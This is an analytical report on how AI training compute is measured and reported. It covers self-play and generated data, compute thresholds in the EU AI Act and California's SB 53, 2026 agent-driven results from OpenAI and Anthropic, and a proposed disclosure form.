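Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied 123 notable systems, counting only the compute used in each system's final training run. They found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, close to OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months. Without seven unusually large runs from the AlphaGo years, the doubling time was 4.5 months. From 2012 to early 2022, it was 5.7 months.

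A very large run makes growth look faster if it comes near the end of the period studied, and slower if it comes near the start. AlphaGo Zero was near the end of the data in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, where it helped make growth look very fast. Sevilla and colleagues describe a later analysis by Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That comparison made growth look almost stalled, and Lyzhov concluded that the doubling time had lengthened to more than two years.

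Sevilla and colleagues also estimated the trend for only the systems that set a new record for compute, with and without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a version of AlphaGo from early 2017. In their text, they report a doubling time of about a year with the two programs, and growth about as fast as before 2016 without them. Their table shows a smaller difference, with doubling times of 8.5 months with the programs and 7.5 months without them. In the table, the trend line fits much better without the two programs, accounting for 93% of the variation instead of 66%.

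To allow for errors, Sevilla and colleagues repeatedly multiplied each estimate by a random number between a half and two. This range covers ordinary mistakes about utilisation, but not a choice of definition that changes a total by a factor of hundreds. They found no consistent trend among game-playing systems, and suggest this may be because there were too few systems or the games were too different. Inconsistent counting of self-play could be another reason, though they don't test it.

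### The same choice in language models

Developers of language models now face this question because they often use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Like AlphaZero, the model produces some of its own training data.

A language model reads and generates text in small pieces called tokens. By the usual formulas, which Epoch AI also uses, a model with *P* weights takes about 2*P* operations to generate a token and 6*P* to train on one. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation takes a quarter of the total operations. Its share is higher if the developer discards some answers instead of training on them.

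| Generated tokens used for training | Share of operations spent on generating |
|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Half | 40% |
| A third | 50% |
| A tenth | 77% |

These shares are calculated from the formulas, not measured from real runs. Real runs also involve scoring the answers and may involve training on the same answer several times. AlphaZero's share was 99.7%.

Measuring compute in chip-hours can give a very different result from counting operations. A model can't write a token until it has written the one before, so chips often spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer trains on every token but uses its chips only a fifth as efficiently during writing as during learning. Writing would then take 63% of the chip-hours but only 25% of the operations. Both figures would be accurate, so a report has to say whether it is counting chip-hours or operations.

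### What the rules in Europe and California count

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should count these operations and use both of the disputed definitions.

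A developer adds up a model's cumulative compute to find out whether it has systemic risk. This total generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For other general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the weights.

Cumulative compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (data that a model has produced), unless the data is publicly accessible. The compute used to generate discarded data counts too. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find those ten.

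A developer might object that it often generates data before deciding what to use it for, so it can't easily assign the compute to one model. The guidelines partly address this by excluding failed data-generation experiments. But it may be hard to tell a failed experiment from a batch of rejected samples. If a developer generates a million answers, finds most of them poor, changes the instructions and starts again, the first million could count as either.

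The Commission also leaves out safety testing, exploratory research that only informs the developers, and the training of separate models that score answers. When a new model learns from an older one's output, the Commission doesn't count the older model's training. The total therefore excludes most development compute, even under the broader definition.

The exception for public data could have odd effects when a developer publishes data it generated itself. The Commission's reason for the exception is that synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the web, but a developer knows which data it generated. If DeepMind had put AlphaZero's games online, as Facebook did with ELF OpenGo's, the exception would apparently have cut the run's cumulative compute from 9.7 × 10²¹ operations to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ without changing the network.

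California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has a simpler definition. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

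SB 53 doesn't mention generated data. The computing used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning presumably counts as part of that stage. It's less clear whether a developer has to count the computing used to generate data with another model before training began.

Neither law would apply to a program that only plays chess, but AlphaZero's run shows how far apart the definitions are.

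| Definition | AlphaZero's chess run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| EU, models without systemic risk | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| EU, test for systemic risk | 9.7 × 10²¹ |
| EU, test for systemic risk, if the games were public | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| California | probably 9.7 × 10²¹ |

The California figure assumes that self-play is part of the "original training run". It also depends on counting integer operations, because AlphaZero's self-play chips did their matrix arithmetic in integers.

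The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they expect to be within 30% of the true figure and record their assumptions. The plausible range for AlphaZero's total extends about 50% either side of the main estimate, so an outsider couldn't meet that standard from the published figures, though DeepMind probably could from its own records.

California's definition may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider how simple a definition is to apply and whether outsiders can check it. A definition that leaves out discarded samples would do better on both counts, because outsiders seldom know how many there were. But a developer's total would then look smaller the more selective it was about its data.

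### Two results from 2026

Companies still announce how many hours a result took, though models that have already been trained now often do the work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model working with tools such as code) running at once. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started.

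Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Finding it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at API prices, the rates outside customers pay to run a model from their own software. The post also describes an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method.

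| | Navier–Stokes | HAWK | Weakened AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for a computer-checked version | about 60 hours, including checks | about a week |
| Agents at once | about 10,000 | several, number not given | not given |
| Tokens written | 130 billion | not given | 1 billion |
| Cost | "millions of dollars" | about $100,000 | about $100,000 |
| Chips and operations | not given | not given | not given |

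The cost of the Navier–Stokes work comes from a press call that Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes.

If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems after a smaller group had solved a related problem, the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. If the large group ran only for the remaining 38 hours, the total was about 43 agent-years. Each agent would have written between 41 and 95 tokens a second, depending on the true total.

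Agent-hours can't be converted into chip-hours, because one chip may serve many agents and a large model may need many chips. The number of tokens is more useful, but converting it into operations requires the model's size, which OpenAI hasn't published. A hypothetical model using 100 billion weights for each token would have done 2.6 × 10²² operations to write 130 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as AlphaZero's chess run. This estimate grows in proportion to the number of weights used for each token. It excludes the operations needed for reading, which could be numerous when thousands of agents are exchanging messages.

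Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI's agents tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which fits what the executives said. But the work used a more capable internal model with no public price, and Willison's calculation covers only the tokens written.

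OpenAI deserves credit for also reporting the larger total. Of the tokens in that total, 57% were used on other problems, including the Euler equations. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so some of that other work contributed to the proof. Neither total includes training the model, which was still going on while the agents worked.

A reader can work out that the HAWK attack cost about $1,700 an hour, but not how much computing it used. The AES attack gives a rough guide, because the same model produced a billion tokens for about the same money. If the HAWK attack took a similar number, the Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 times as many. This is a guess, because the two attacks may have involved very different amounts of reading.

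The times don't cover the same work either. The 60 hours for HAWK include verification, while OpenAI's 88 hours leave out the 17 hours it took to produce the computer-checked proof. For AES, the model found a method in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anyone asking how quickly AI can produce a trustworthy result would want to include that month.

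### A form for reporting compute

The form below would have prevented most of the confusion over AlphaZero. It separates chips by what they did, so readers can tell whether a total includes self-play. It also gives the conditions under which AlphaZero reached each target. "Blank" means DeepMind didn't publish the item in its two papers or its blog post. The last column gives estimates based on the figures DeepMind did publish.

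| Item | Published for the chess run | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips generating data | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | |
| Chips updating weights | 64 or 16 second-generation TPUs | probably 16 boards of four chips |
| Hours | 9 in total, 4 to pass Stockfish | |
| Chip-hours for self-play | blank | 45,000 in total, 20,000 to pass Stockfish |
| Utilisation | blank | 65% for self-play, 28% for the learner |
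| Type of arithmetic | blank | 8-bit whole numbers for self-play |
| Operations generating data | blank | 9.7 × 10²¹ (range 5 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²²) |
| Operations updating weights | blank | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Samples generated | 44 million games | 4.05 billion positions |
| Samples used | 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions | 2.87 billion positions, including any repeats |
| Target reached at 4 hours | rating above Stockfish's at one second a move | |
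| Result after 9 hours | 64 points from 100 games at a minute a move, on four TPUs | |
| Repeats | similar results, number blank | |
| Development compute | blank | |
| Price and its basis | blank | $100,000–$300,000 to rent in early 2018 |

DeepMind left many lines blank, but it published enough for others to fill in all of them except the number of repeats and the development compute. It could have given rough figures for those two with little effort, such as "three repeats" or "about ten times the final run" (both invented examples).

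Companies may not want to reveal how many chips they have or how large their models are. They could still publish the number of operations for each stage, rounded to one significant figure, which would reveal much less. For work by agents, the form would need to include the tokens read and written, the attempts on other problems, and the time people spent checking the result. OpenAI and Anthropic each published some of these for their 2026 results, but they chose different ones, which makes their results hard to compare.
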